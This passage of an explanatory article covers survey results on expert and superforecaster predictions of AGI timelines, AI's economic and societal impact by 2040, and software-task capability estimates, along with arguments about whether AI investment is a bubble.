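If those experts are right, GDP is a poor test even of very advanced AI, because growth of 4% would be only two percentage points above the usual forecast and could take years to distinguish from an ordinary period of strong growth. They disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of how capable AI would affect it, not of how fast AI would improve. Two economists could therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still forecast very different GDP.

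In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert expected AGI by 2050. The institute also asked how much AI would affect society by 2040. Experts and superforecasters both predicted a larger effect than they had in summer 2025, although national statistics had shown little change since then. On a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the average forecast among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

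Some of the experts' forecasts about AI's abilities already look too cautious. The median expert in the survey predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would be those that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. If the experts underestimated progress by this much over eight months, their AGI timelines may also be too long, though success on software tasks is a limited guide to other work.

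Some forecasters do cite economic evidence. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some argued that high company valuations and the rush to build data centers were signs of a bubble. Others expected better AI agents to let companies increase revenue dramatically without hiring more people. These arguments are about investors' expectations and future sales, so forecasters could make either one whether or not AI had yet raised national productivity.
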